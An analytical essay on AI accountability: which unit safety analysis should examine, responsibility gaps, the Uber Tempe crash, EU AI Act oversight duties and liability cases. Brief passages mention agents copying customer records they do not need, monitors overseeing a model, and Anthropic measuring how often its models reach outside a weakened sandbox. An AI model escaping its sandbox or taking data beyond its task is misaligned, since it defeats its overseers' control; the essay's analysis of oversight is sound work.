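The useful unit for safety analysis depends mostly on who can still change the outcome before harm occurs, which can vary over a single day. For example, a developer might approve an agent's commands one at a time in the morning, switch to automatic approval after lunch, and leave the agent running overnight with access to customer records.

In the morning, when the developer reviews the agent's requests, safety analysis should treat the two as one unit. The company could mix harmless imitations of dangerous requests with the real ones and count how many of the imitations the developer refuses. In the afternoon, analysing the two together is still useful for slow mistakes, such as a bad design, because the developer can interrupt. It is much less useful for a deletion that takes one second, which leaves little time to interrupt.

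When an agent works overnight with little human involvement, safety analysis should treat the model alone as the unit, as it should for a limit on the model's help with weapons. Before the developer goes home, the company needs to know whether the agent will copy records it doesn't need.

The organisation becomes the unit of analysis when the question is why the agent could reach the records, whether the monitor works on this particular model, or who can stop a run overnight. It is also the natural unit for a team of agents, because the organisation assigns their roles and can put one of them in charge of safety. Anthropic's risk assessment already partly takes this approach. An April 2026 update from the company defines the threat as a model with powerful access "within an organization" that tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions.

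Agents that belong to different people may have no organisation in common. Paliskara and colleagues warn that a shared workspace may not have a team lead. When fifty patients' agents compete for one clinic's appointments, no patient can test the agents as a group, and no single developer supplies all the models. The clinic probably has to test them together, since it runs the calendar and can require an agent to read its messages before booking.

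## Responsibility, authority and blame in a joint system

An analyst who studies a whole company to learn why an AI agent could reach customer records has not yet decided whom to blame. After an accident, people tend to ask who is "accountable" as if that were one question, but it can mean any of three:

- What explains the outcome?
- Who is morally responsible for it, in the sense of deserving blame?
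- Who must answer for it, by telling the people affected what happened, compensating them and preventing a repeat?

Causing a harm, deserving blame and having a duty to respond do not always go together. If lightning disables a ward's monitors and a patient dies, the lightning helps to explain the death and perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the hospital still has to speak to the family and protect its power supply. A nurse who sleeps through a shift deserves blame even if every patient stays well.

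*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility: culpability, a person's duty to explain their actions to others, a public agency's duty to explain its decisions to citizens, and an "active" duty to pursue shared goals such as preventing harm. A doctor who relies on an opaque program, for example, may be blameless but unable to explain a diagnosis to the patient.

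### From explanation to blame

Suppose the emergency department's patient with sepsis dies because the triage nurse relied on an out-of-date rating from the AI assistant. The best explanation may be how the nurse and the assistant worked together. Someone might conclude that the pair deserves the blame because the pair failed.

A joint system can explain an outcome without being to blame for it. An explanation can cite anything that would have changed the outcome, including the layout of a screen. Blame requires someone who knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias treats this condition as part of our sense of justice. A nurse working with AI software may meet it, but the pair doesn't, because the two don't form an additional person who knows everything they hold between them. Answering for the outcome requires someone who will still be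 there later and has the means to put things right. The hospital can do this because it has a complaints office and a budget, but the pair has no money and breaks up at the end of the shift.

An investigator can explain an outcome by studying the human–AI pair without blaming the pair or holding it accountable, though the choice of what to study still influences both judgements. To judge the nurse fairly, an investigator needs to know what the screen showed and how long the nurse had to look at it, which a test of the assistant alone would not record. But an investigator who studies only the nurse and the assistant will learn nothing about the committee that configured the assistant, and so is unlikely to blame its members.

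### The responsibility–authority double bind

Woods pointed out that people who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over authority and responsibility together. The user of Woods's computer consultant kept all the responsibility for the outcome but in practice gave up much of the authority, because they could only accept or reject the machine's answer.

Woods thought the user could end up rejecting every answer, perhaps by finding or inventing evidence that the machine is unreliable. Or the user could give up deciding and accept every answer, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious. According to Woods, researchers had already observed this double bind with decision aids that did not use AI.

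Which ending is likelier depends partly on how an employer treats mistakes. Let $p$ be the nurse's estimate of the chance that the machine is wrong, $B_o$ the blame for a mistaken override and $B_a$ the blame for accepting a wrong answer. A nurse who cared only about avoiding blame would override the machine when

$$p > \frac{B_o}{B_o + B_a}$$

If the hospital treats a mistaken override as four times as serious as accepting a wrong rating, the threshold for overriding is 0.8, and a nurse who is 70% sure that the rating is wrong will still accept it. If the hospital treats accepting a wrong rating as four times as serious, the threshold falls to 0.2, and the nurse will reject some ratings that are probably right. Most nurses also care about the patient, so real behaviour should be less extreme, but a hospital could push its staff in either direction without changing the software.

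A policy that gives the nurse "the final decision" doesn't remove the bind if the nurse has no time to get an override approved. The nurse needs other options, such as repeating the readings or asking what the rating was based on, and enough time to use them.

### The crumple zone, the gap and the many hands

A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had limited control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, took the term from the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, because the blame falls on the nearest human operator.

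Elish's examples include the operators at Three Mile Island. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had misread the plant's condition, but they were relying on a badly designed control room, and the plant's managers had put up with a recurring blockage for weeks rather than shut down the reactor.

A *responsibility gap* arises when nobody has enough control over a machine to deserve blame for what it does. Matthias introduced the idea in 2004, mainly about machines that learn while in use. One example is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The operator gave no bad command, and the maker could not have predicted the behaviour because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias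 concluded that society must either give up such machines, which seemed unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will not cover them.

The *problem of many hands* arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The problem is older than AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci credit the idea to Dennis Thompson and Mark Bovens, who wrote about organisations.

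The death of the patient with sepsis could illustrate any of these, depending on what happened beforehand:

| What happened | What happens to the blame | Name |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital gave the nurse 20 seconds per patient and a screen that hid the age of the readings, then blamed the nurse | It falls on someone with little control | Moral crumple zone |
| The supplier left the age of the readings off the screen, a manager cut re-checks and a committee restricted overrides, none of them knowing about the others | No single contribution seems to justify it | Many hands |
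| The assistant went on learning after installation and began to underrate such patients, in a way nobody could have foreseen or noticed in time | Nobody deserves it | Responsibility gap |

The problem of many hands and the moral crumple zone can occur together. A hospital that can't decide whether the supplier, the manager or the committee is responsible may end up blaming the nurse.

Responsibility gaps are probably rarer than Matthias suggests. A developer can't predict every action of an AI system, but can often measure how frequently it takes a certain kind of action. Anthropic has measured how often its models reach outside a weakened sandbox, so it could hardly call the next such incident unforeseeable, even if nobody could have predicted which task would lead to it. Testing a model separately from its users therefore narrows the gap, because the developer learns enough to be fairly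 blamed. Matthias accepts a related point, that a maker may be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without proper warnings.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained data from the car and its cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

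| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object that is not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | About 45 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object, and the predicted path between standing still and driving along the next lane |
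| 2.6 to 2.5 | 44.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, first standing still and then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | She is an unknown object again, now partly in the car's path, and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | She is a bicycle fully in the car's path. It is too late to steer around her, and the software starts a one-second pause before any emergency braking |
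| 0.2 | 40.5 | The pause ends, an alert sounds and the software starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. The operator got no alert when the pause began. Once it ended, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision, not if it could only make one less severe.

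The operator looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Records showed her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time. The operator told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. Her lawyers later said she was looking at a work messaging program on her company phone while the programme played on another phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023).

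Uber had made several decisions that left the car more dependent on her. It switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between two sources of commands. Volvo later ran simulations that assumed ideal sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

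In the autumn of 2017 Uber had also cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as Cruise, used two. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. When supervisors did review them, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, so the company had good reason to expect more violations. It had no safety division or formal safety plan.

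The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash, and it attributed all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

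The NTSB says that it does not assign fault or blame, so "probable cause" is supposed only to explain the death. But correcting either the operator's inattention or the disabled brakes would probably have saved Herzberg, so it is hard to see why the inattention is the better explanation. Ranking the operator first looks more like a judgement about who broke a clear rule. By contrast, the NTSB addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations, namely the federal road safety agency, Arizona, an association of state vehicle officials and Uber.

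In the criminal case, only the operator was convicted. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, a county attorney who took the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Her letter gives no reasons (Polk, 2019). Prosecutors later charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

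Elish opens her article with this crash, but the operator is only partly a moral crumple zone, because she could have braked at any time and had chosen to break a rule meant to protect people like Herzberg. A clearer case would be an operator who looked down for three seconds to record an event on the tablet, as Uber required, and then took all the blame. The crash does fit Elish's idea in that nobody at Uber faced criminal punishment for decisions that made one person's lapse so dangerous.

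The crash is not a good example of Matthias's gap. The software discarded Herzberg's track because people had designed it to. Uber also trained its operators to expect pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, so the company knew the situation would arise.

### Does a joint analysis let everyone off?

A joint analysis finds more causes than a search for one culprit, so it could make it easier for people to escape blame. Each person involved can point to the other causes, and a company may prefer to admit that its "safety culture" failed because that accuses nobody in particular. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that when people can regularly escape blame, they have less reason to take care, and victims are less likely to receive compensation.

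Part of the objection assumes that blame is a fixed quantity, so each person's share shrinks as more people are blamed. Volvo's brakes avoided the collision in 85% of the simulations. If an attentive operator would have avoided it in 90%, the two figures add up to 175%, so they can't be shares of a single total. Uber's decision to disable the brakes doesn't reduce the operator's duty to watch the road, and her failure to watch it doesn't excuse Uber. Blame therefore need not shrink when an analyst finds more causes, but an organisation can still use a long list of causes as a reason to do nothing.

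One reply, from Sidney Dekker's book *Just Culture*, is that people who expect punishment will hide their mistakes, and the organisation will then stop learning from them. Someone also has to draw the line between an honest mistake and negligence, so it matters who has the power to do so. Dekker would ask who has been hurt, what they need and whose job it is to provide it, rather than which rule someone broke and how severe the penalty should be. Under this approach, being accountable includes giving a full account of what happened.

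Uber's arrangements show why this might help. The company encouraged operators to report their own violations and each other's, but its stated penalty for using a phone at the wheel was dismissal. An operator who was struggling to stay alert, and had started to use a phone to pass the time, would have been taking a considerable risk by mentioning it. (The NTSB does not say whether anyone kept quiet for this reason.)

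Just culture is a weaker reply when the employer runs the process, because a company that forgives its operator may also forgive its managers, and the victim's family may have no say. Understanding why people get bored also doesn't settle how to treat someone who watches television while travelling at 45 mph. An organisation can learn from such a case and still dismiss the person.

Another reply is to assign duties according to who had the information and the power to act. For Tempe, the result might look like this:

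| Task | Who had the information | Who had the power |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the road | The operator | The operator |
| Notice that operators were using phones | Supervisors, who had the recordings | Supervisors and managers |
| Keep effective emergency braking | Uber's engineers and Volvo | Uber, with Volvo's help |
| Decide how many people ride in each car | Uber's managers | Uber's managers |
| Check a developer's safety plan before it tests on public roads | Nobody at the state, because Arizona did not ask for one | Arizona |

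Here the joint analysis identifies, for each party, a specific task it could have done. This is the better answer to the objection, because it makes it harder for anyone to avoid responsibility by blaming "the system".

Responsibility is harder to assign when the people who know about a problem are not the people who can fix it. Nurses on a ward may know that most alerts are false, while only a committee can change the threshold. If people were responsible only for what they knew, the committee could avoid blame by never asking the nurses, and Uber's supervisors could avoid it by never watching the recordings. People with the power to fix a problem should therefore also have a duty to make reasonable efforts to find out about it. After a death, it is easy to overestimate how much checking was reasonable to expect, because it is then obvious which recording mattered.

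### What happens after an AI error

There is very little evidence on which of these arrangements works. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 reports. Thirteen described systems that clearly behaved like agents, and only two of those evaluated nurses and AI working together on live cases. None of the 28 compared ways of assigning accountability, or evaluated how an organisation investigated an AI error or made amends for it.

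The review distinguishes between carrying out a task, having authority over the decision, and being accountable for it. A nurse's signature on an AI-generated record shows that a checkpoint existed, but not that the nurse had the information, time and practical ability to stop a mistake. El Arab and colleagues recommend that anyone accountable for an AI system be able to control the relevant risk. Before installing an AI system, a hospital should specify who can suspend it, who will investigate incidents, and who will tell patients and arrange a remedy.

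These recommendations are sensible, but nobody has tested them. El Arab and colleagues raise a concern, based on their review, that nurses will answer for outputs they can't control, but they didn't observe this happening. They searched only English-language journal articles, so the review may have missed good hospital procedures that no article mentions. The lack of evidence is not very surprising, because studies of new systems are often too small or too short to include a serious error.

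The Tempe crash offers some evidence about what prompts repair, though it is only one case. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on and installed cameras that raised an alert if the operator looked away for several seconds. These changes came before Polk's decision and more than four years before the operator's guilty plea, so her punishment can't have prompted them. Fear of prosecution and Arizona's suspension of Uber's tests may have helped. Arizona had not changed its requirements for other companies by the time the NTSB reported, 20 months after the crash.

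A hospital could study this without waiting for a death by running a simulation in which the triage assistant starts to underrate how urgent patients' conditions are. Half the teams would have a named person with the power to switch the assistant off. The hospital would measure how long each team took to stop using the assistant and how many of the affected patients the team traced. It could then give one group of reviewers an account of the nurse's actions alone and another group a joint analysis, and ask both who should do what next. If the second group named fewer people or proposed vaguer duties, that would be some evidence for the worry that joint analysis spreads blame.

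## How law divides duties between maker, employer and user

Legislators and courts have to assign duties without waiting for such experiments. Some of their rules cover the AI product, and others cover the person who used it. A few require a judgement about how the two work together, though a court usually still has to divide responsibility between separate parties.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

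The EU's AI Act reserves many of its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software that sorts patients in emergency departments. It divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. For the triage assistant, the provider is the software supplier and the deployer is the hospital. The triage nurse is neither, so she or he has no duties under these rules.

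Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider has to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee it must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
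- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The article's unit of analysis is the product, but its standard describes what a person can do with that product, so the article comes close to requiring a joint analysis of the two.

The item on automation bias is weaker than it looks because it concerns awareness of the tendency, not resistance to it. A supplier might therefore argue that an on-screen warning is enough. In Liu's logic-problem data, a tutorial did not noticeably improve people's answers after wrong advice, which suggests that awareness may not help much. This article is also addressed to the supplier, while the hospital controls many causes of over-reliance, such as the number of patients waiting.

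The supplier can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to follow the supplier's instructions and monitor the system. If the hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, it must suspend use and report the problem. It must also assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The word "authority" addresses part of Woods's double bind. However, the hospital remains free to organise its own resources, and the article doesn't specify how many minutes a nurse should have for each patient.

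The Act does specify a number of people in one case, when software identifies someone remotely, for example from a camera image. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. If each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. But the rule doesn't ensure that their errors are independent, and if both simply trust the software's confidence score, 10% could still get through.

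### Does anyone have to prove that oversight works?

Neither article requires a test of whether the people overseeing a system catch its errors. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics they choose in advance. It doesn't mention a trial with users, though a regulator could perhaps read it together with Article 14 as calling for one. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that defining when oversight is "effective", or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough, is an open challenge, and that testing for compliance is likely to be complex.

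Technical standards could fill this gap. They are voluntary, but the European Commission considers them decisive for legal certainty because they help companies know what to do and authorities know what to check. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their August 2025 deadline for writing them.

Until there is a standard, companies will probably offer paperwork. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, has published a warning that teams point to an organisation chart as evidence of human oversight and assume it is enough. A chart could show that the triage nurse is in charge of checking the assistant's ratings without showing that the nurse has 20 seconds to do it.

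### When these rules apply

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in producing the standards and in setting up national authorities. The amendments took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original date, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates:

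| Type of high-risk system | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency triage or ranking job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate (Annex I), such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption depends on the product's design alone. If a private hospital cut its nurses' time per patient from five minutes to 20 seconds, the joint system would change greatly, but the assistant would still be exempt because its design had not changed.

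The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support this. The preamble to the amendments also narrows the meaning of "safety component". A system intended solely to assist its user does not count as having a safety function, even though bad assistance can lead the user into a dangerous mistake. Such a system can still be high-risk for other reasons, such as its use being on the Annex III list.

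### Product liability in Europe

An injured person in the EU can seek compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, but not under the AI Act's oversight rules. The EU adopted the directive in 2024, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The claimant has to show that the product was defective, but not that the maker was careless.

The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that its own later updates introduce.

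A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding this must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. According to the preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator losing concentration. The court therefore assesses the product in foreseeable use, which is much closer to a joint system than the product in the laboratory. If the triage assistant's screen hid the age of the readings, and the supplier could have foreseen that nurses would not have time to look it up, the supplier could hardly defend itself by arguing that a careful nurse would have done so.

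The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That is difficult for a patient who has never seen the software, so the directive gives claimants some help:

- Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
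- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. The presumption about safety rules may eventually connect the directive to the AI Act. Once Article 14 applies, a patient who shows that the supplier broke it should find it easier to prove a defect. A hospital's breach of Article 26 would not help the patient in the same way, because the directive covers products, not medical care.

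If a defective AI assistant and a careless nurse both contributed to the harm, the supplier still owes the patient full compensation and can try to recover part of it from the hospital afterwards. The patient doesn't have to wait for the supplier, the hospital and their insurers to agree on how to split it. If the patient was partly at fault, a court can reduce the compensation.

### A jury divides a crash

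A Florida jury had to decide for itself how to divide responsibility for a fatal crash between Tesla and the driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report.

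In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla argued that only the driver was to blame, because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let people use the system on roads it was not designed for and had given them too much confidence in it. In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to the driver. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million.

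The jurors evidently did not think the driver's inattention excused the maker of a system that drivers could be expected to rely on too much. In the Tempe case, by contrast, only the operator faced punishment. The two cases aren't directly comparable, though, because a civil jury can divide fault by percentage, while a criminal court has to convict or acquit each defendant.

In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in its case before a federal appeals court. They want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which they say is the maximum under Florida law. They argue that excessive punitive damages discourage innovation that benefits society.

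The jury's division of fault could also affect this dispute. A limit of three times Tesla's $43 million share would be $129 million, which would cut the punitive damages by about a third. But if $43 million is 33% of the compensatory damages, the full amount was about $130 million, and a limit of three times that, or $390 million, would not reduce the punitive damages.

### Doctors who override an AI

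In a malpractice case the unit is usually the clinician, and the AI's advice is one of the circumstances. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on experiments with mock jurors by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. In the first, published in 2025, more than 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a scan and was being sued. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, give these results for the brain bleed:

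| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 73% |
| The AI flagged it, and participants learned that half of its flags are false alarms | 49% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. The share who found against the radiologist was 17 percentage points higher when the AI had correctly flagged the abnormality than when there was no AI. In the cancer case, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the abnormality and 64% when it had missed it. The difference between 56% and 50% could be due to chance.

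A court sees only the AI flags that the radiologist should have followed, because nobody sues when a radiologist correctly dismisses a false alarm. Jurors who see only such cases could easily assume that the AI is nearly always right, which may be why the error rates made such a difference to the mock jurors.

These results give radiologists a reason to follow advice that looks wrong. Juries can therefore create the same double bind as employers. Suppose a radiologist disagrees with 100 of the AI's flags and is mistaken about five. If the radiologist dismisses all 100, five patients go untreated. If all five sued and real juries behaved like the participants, the radiologist would lose between three and four cases on average. Ordering another scan for all 100 patients avoids those lawsuits, and somebody else pays for the 95 unnecessary scans. The patients may well benefit, since five of them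 get treatment in time. The same incentive is much more dangerous if following the advice means an operation or a toxic drug.

Another experiment suggests that the incentive is weaker when the AI's advice is unusual. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated and extended a US experiment from Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*. Their participants read about a cancer patient whom a dose of chemotherapy had harmed. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the physician had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful physicians could have made the same decision. The average ratings from 1,202 US adults were:

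| | AI recommended the standard dose | AI recommended a non-standard dose |
|---|---|---|
| Physician accepted | 5.45 | 5.16 |
| Physician rejected | 4.74 | 5.03 |

Physicians who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if it hadn't. Those who gave a non-standard dose scored 5.16 if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if it hadn't. For either dose, agreeing with the AI raised the score by 0.42 points. Giving the standard dose raised it by another 0.29. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, these two effects worked against each other, and physicians scored about the same whether they accepted or rejected the advice.

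So a doctor who distrusts an AI's unusual treatment advice seems to risk little by giving standard care instead. The 248 German physicians in the experiment, who stood in for the medical experts German courts rely on, also rated following and rejecting non-standard advice as about equally reasonable. A radiologist has less protection, because there is no standard answer to fall back on when the dispute is about what a scan shows.

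How the radiologist used the AI also mattered to jurors. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a second experiment by Bernstein's group, in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered another missed brain bleed. About 75% found that a radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty, compared with 53% for one who read it twice, although the error and outcome were the same. The jurors were judging how the radiologist and the AI worked together, as a joint analysis would recommend, but they had no evidence about which way of working catches more bleeds. In the heart-sound experiment, answering before seeing the AI's advice did not help the doctors, so a hospital could adopt a procedure that makes juries less likely to find fault without helping patients.

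All these participants read a short description and answered alone, without hearing lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. Real cases are also scarce. KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026) reports that Richard Anderson, who runs the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the US, has seen almost no lawsuits related to AI. But fear of a lawsuit may change what doctors do even if few patients sue. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients. The association also wants AI companies to carry insurance and disclose how well their products perform. Protecting physicians this way would reduce the pressure to follow the AI's advice, but it could also give them less reason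 to check it.

### Why the law needs separate parties

These rules differ in who owes the duty and in what a court or regulator examines:

| Rule | Who owes the duty | What the court or regulator examines |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | The product, judged by what a person can do with it |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | The organisation's staff and procedures |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer | The product in foreseeable use |
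| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Manufacturer and driver | The driver and the car together, then each party's share |
| Malpractice | Clinician | The clinician's decision, given the AI's advice |

None of them places a duty on the pair, and there is a good argument that none should. People can obey a rule only if they know in advance what it requires and have the power to do it. The triage supplier has no control over how many nurses the hospital hires, and the hospital can't retrain the model. If the law required the nurses and the assistant together to catch 90% of dangerous errors, a supplier with an excellent product could break it because a hospital had cut its staff. An insurer would struggle to price that risk, and the supplier might refuse to sell to understaffed hospitals, some of which may need the help most.

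This argument seems right about duties, but it doesn't apply to evidence. A joint test can help a court to judge each party's separate duty. Suppose the hospital and the supplier measured how many out-of-date ratings nurses catch under four conditions:

| | Five minutes per patient | 20 seconds per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Screen shows the age of the readings | 80% | 45% |
| Screen hides it | 40% | 35% |

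On the real ward, the screen hid the age of the readings and nurses had only 20 seconds, so they caught 35% of errors. The test shows that each party's failure would have mattered even if the other had done its job. Hiding the age of the readings halved the share of errors that nurses caught even when they had enough time, and the shortage of time nearly halved it even when the screen showed the age. These results can help a court decide whether the supplier met its duty under Article 14 and the hospital its duty under Article 26.

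The test can't determine a percentage like the one the Florida jury had to give. The two failures together caused a 45-point drop. The screen accounts for 40 of those points if the court counts it first, but only 10 if the court counts the shortage of time first. The supplier's share of the loss could therefore be anywhere from 22% to 89%. No experiment can settle the figure, so someone has to choose it on grounds of fairness.

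In a malpractice case, results from testing doctors and AI together could show what other competent doctors do with the same advice. The physicians in the CORA experiment failed to adopt correct advice in 61 of 171 cases, so a jury might hesitate to treat one such failure as negligent, though it could still find a common mistake unreasonable. In a product liability case, Joint Activity Testing could show whether a supplier should have foreseen that users would follow bad advice.

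The aviation researchers Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, propose assessing an AI system together with its operators from early in development, and including liability and responsibility alongside safety. They applied the framework to an assistant that helps air traffic controllers sequence aircraft. The framework does not cover generative AI or systems that adapt while in use, and no regulator requires it.

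A supplier might prefer not to have this evidence. If its own trial showed that nurses miss most of the assistant's errors, a patient's lawyer could ask a court to order the supplier to disclose the results, but a supplier that never ran the trial would have nothing to disclose. The standards bodies could remove this advantage of not testing by requiring suppliers to include a test with users in what they show under Article 14. They have about a year before the first of the new deadlines.
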